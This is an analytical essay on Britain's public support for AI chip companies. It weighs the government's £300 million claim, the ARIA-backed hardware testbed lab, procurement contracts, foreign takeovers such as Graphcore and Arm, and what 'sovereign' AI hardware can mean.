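Ministers said in December that they had delivered more than £300 million of support for AI hardware since June. EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026) points out that the government didn't show how it reached that total. The measures in the article add up to about £308 million, but only if one counts the full budgets of the hardware-security and semiconductor-skills programmes and up to £25 million of cloud credits from Amazon. A good part of the £300 million may therefore still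 be unspent.

The same announcement raised the government's support for the lab to £25 million, but ARIA still listed £20 million. If the £25 million replaces the £20 million, the lab has £75 million of public money instead of £70 million.

### The supporters' case

The UK government argues in its plan that a technology proves itself, attracts investment and wins a market position through deployment, and that many British companies will struggle to get past a prototype without credible early customers. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) describes the government's planned chip purchases as a way to stop such companies leaving for the United States.

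The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argues for the lab in *AI hardware startups need a shop window. Britain can provide it.*, an essay that ARIA features on the lab's page. The comparison with a shop window is a good one, because customers would rather see a chip running than read a start-up's own figures, and investors who know little about chips can at least see who else has come to look. ARIA's summary of the essay describes Britain as "uniquely positioned" to deliver the lab. The plan gives some support for this: Britain is strong in chip design, has the largest group of technology start-ups outside the United States and China, and hosts offices of leading AI developers, so people who make hardware, build models and use them are close together. But the United States has more of all three, which makes "uniquely" hard to defend. It is more plausible that Britain could offer a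 test that no large chip maker controls.

When the lab displays a working rack, it also has to show the rack's cost per token and failure rate. Otherwise, visitors would learn little more than they could from the company's own demonstration.

Ministers also point to the size of the market, expecting annual sales of AI chips to reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s. A 5% share would bring in $50 billion, or about £37 billion. This is a distant aspiration. A government study published on the same day as the plan estimated the revenue of Britain's entire semiconductor industry at £10.6 billion in 2024/25 and forecast about £14 billion for 2030, or £17 billion if growth is high. Even the higher forecast is less than half of what a 5% share of AI chip sales alone would bring in.

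Many people who praise the lab or the plan have a stake in them. Sir Andy Hopper chairs CommonAI, which runs the lab. AMD, whose research head calls open testbeds "essential", supplies the GPUs for Cluster 3. James Regan, who welcomed the plan's "coordinated ambition", runs Oriole Networks, the technology partner for the same cluster. These people know the problem well and may be right, but their support is weak evidence that the lab works. The Centre for British Progress is not among the partners that ARIA lists, so its support is somewhat stronger evidence.

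The UK government has also overstated the lab's progress. In June, it said the lab was "already delivering results", but its one example was that Oriole Networks "will deploy" a system there.

### Objections and replies

The sums are tiny by the industry's standards. UnHerd (2026) compares the £1.1 billion with a Goldman Sachs estimate that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will spend $5.3 trillion over five years. At that average rate, and at $1.30 to the pound, the four companies would spend as much as Britain's £1.1 billion plan in about 12 hours, and as much as the lab's £70 million in about 45 minutes.

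Britain can sell to the companies doing that spending without matching it. A supplier that won one-thousandth of the $5.3 trillion would take in $5.3 billion. The plan only has to support a few companies until private investors take over, which has already happened for the largest ones. Fractile's latest funding round raised more than three times the combined value of the three chip contracts.

But if Fractile can raise over £500 million before the lab has tested anything of its own, it hardly needs a public testbed. Lumai and Oriole Networks, which have raised about $10 million and $35 million, have much more to gain from one. The lab looks most useful for companies of that size, and trying to attract famous ones would be a poor use of its budget.

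UnHerd's other complaint is that chip production depends on a dense network of suppliers in East Asia, and no British grant will persuade all of them to move. The plan concedes most of this. It says Britain won't try "to replicate every part of global supply chains" and acknowledges that small companies struggle to get access to the most advanced factories.

Supporters can reply that chip design is a good business even without a factory. NVIDIA, the world's most valuable company, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. But NVIDIA places enormous orders, and a start-up with one design will be near the back of the queue when factories are full. The government's Council for Science and Technology (CST) recommended negotiating access for British start-ups, both with manufacturers and in trade agreements. The plan offers a network of manufacturing partners, which could help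 with introductions, but a place in the queue would help start-ups more.

A start-up could also spend a year of its engineers' time on the lab's rack, get a good result and still have no customer. The December contracts are the best answer to this concern so far, because they show that the British state will buy from young chip companies. They are weaker evidence that a pilot leads to a purchase, since two of the three winners have no cluster in the lab. The £250 million procurement will be a better test: if companies that did well in the lab win a large part of it, the route from test to purchase exists. The government could strengthen the link now by promising to let bidders use the lab's measurements as evidence of performance.

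State orders can't support these companies for long, because the £400 million for specialised chips covers several suppliers over about three years. The companies will then need private customers, who will care more about the price and the software than about who bought the first machine.

#### Sales to foreign owners

Even a successful company might not stay British-owned. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought the Bristol chip designer Graphcore in 2024. The AI Now Institute recalls similar regret over Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London AI company. In 2018, the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked that sale.

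The two cases point to different remedies. DeepMind was a promising company that a richer one wanted to buy. Graphcore had working chips and well-known investors but too few customers, a problem that an early order from the state is meant to fix. Such an order might have kept Graphcore independent, or it might have left the public sector with machines from a company that failed anyway.

Ministers can block a takeover on national security grounds under a 2021 Act, but frequent vetoes would put off investors who hope to profit from a sale. The Sovereign AI Fund's shares give the state some say in a company, though a small stake can't stop the other owners from selling. The contracts in the £180 million scheme let companies keep the intellectual property they create, which makes the scheme attractive to them, but whoever buys the company gets that property too.

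Foreign firms are already involved. CapitalG, owned by Google's parent company, joined Fractile's November round. An American firm will manage the hardware fund that the British Business Bank is backing with up to £150 million. The plan's leading example of a British success is Arm, whose chip designs are in most of the world's phones. SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and kept most of the shares when it listed the company in New York in 2023. Arm's headquarters and many of its engineers are still in Cambridge, so foreign ownership doesn't always move the work abroad.

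### What "sovereign" can mean

The word covers several kinds of control, and a chip designed in Britain and made elsewhere provides only some of them.

| What Britain has | What it protects against | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on British soil | A foreign cloud company withdrawing its service | No replacements or spare parts |
| The design of the chip | A foreign chip maker refusing to sell | The factory stops production, or a foreign company buys the designer |
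| The factory | Losing access to factories abroad | Materials and machine tools still come from abroad |
| A product that others need | Pressure from other governments | Customers find an alternative |

The first kind is the easiest to get, and it doesn't require a British chip. Doubleword's contract, for example, provides open models on what the Cabinet Office calls sovereign infrastructure, whoever made the processors. This kind is also more durable than it sounds, because a chip already in a British data centre will go on working for years if supplies are cut off, whereas a cloud service can stop overnight. Cutting off supplies would instead threaten the next purchase of chips.

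A British design would partly help with that next purchase. The designer can decide whom to sell to, and British experts can inspect the design for security flaws. But an advanced design is tailored to one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another manufacturer can take a year or more. American export rules can also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American tools. A British chip made in Taiwan would reduce dependence on NVIDIA but not on Taiwan.

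The government's test for whether a company is British enough for Sovereign AI to support is loose. According to the Cabinet Office, a company needs only its founders, its leadership, its operating headquarters or a large share of its staff to be in Britain. The test does not consider who owns the company or where its chips are made. It is reasonable for a jobs policy, but it would do little to secure supplies in a crisis.

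Ministers in the two governments have also described the goal differently. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Liz Kendall, Starmer's technology secretary, paired support for British companies with closer work among "middle power" countries. Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, talks about building AI chips at home and says Britain can't "rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the programmes have hardly changed. They still pay mainly for design, testing and purchases, and provide no money for a factory that could make the most advanced chips.

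Narayan also argues that countries that build chips "will build leverage", and Coleman and Lawrence want leverage to be the new taskforce's only mission. Leverage is the meaning that fits the plan best, because Britain would need to make something that other countries would struggle to replace, rather than make everything. Arm's designs come close to that. None of the lab's partners has come close yet, since a foreign government loses nothing if it can't buy a product that its own companies don't use. Leverage would therefore have to come from sales abroad, and a public purchase can only be a first step towards them.

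A shortage of workers may be the tightest limit on all of this. The plan estimates that the semiconductor industry will be short of 10,400 workers by 2030, with the worst gap in chip design. The total shortfall is nearly two-thirds of the 16,350 people the industry employed in 2024/25. A company that can't hire enough designers in Bristol or Cambridge will open an office where it can hire them, even if the state is its first customer.
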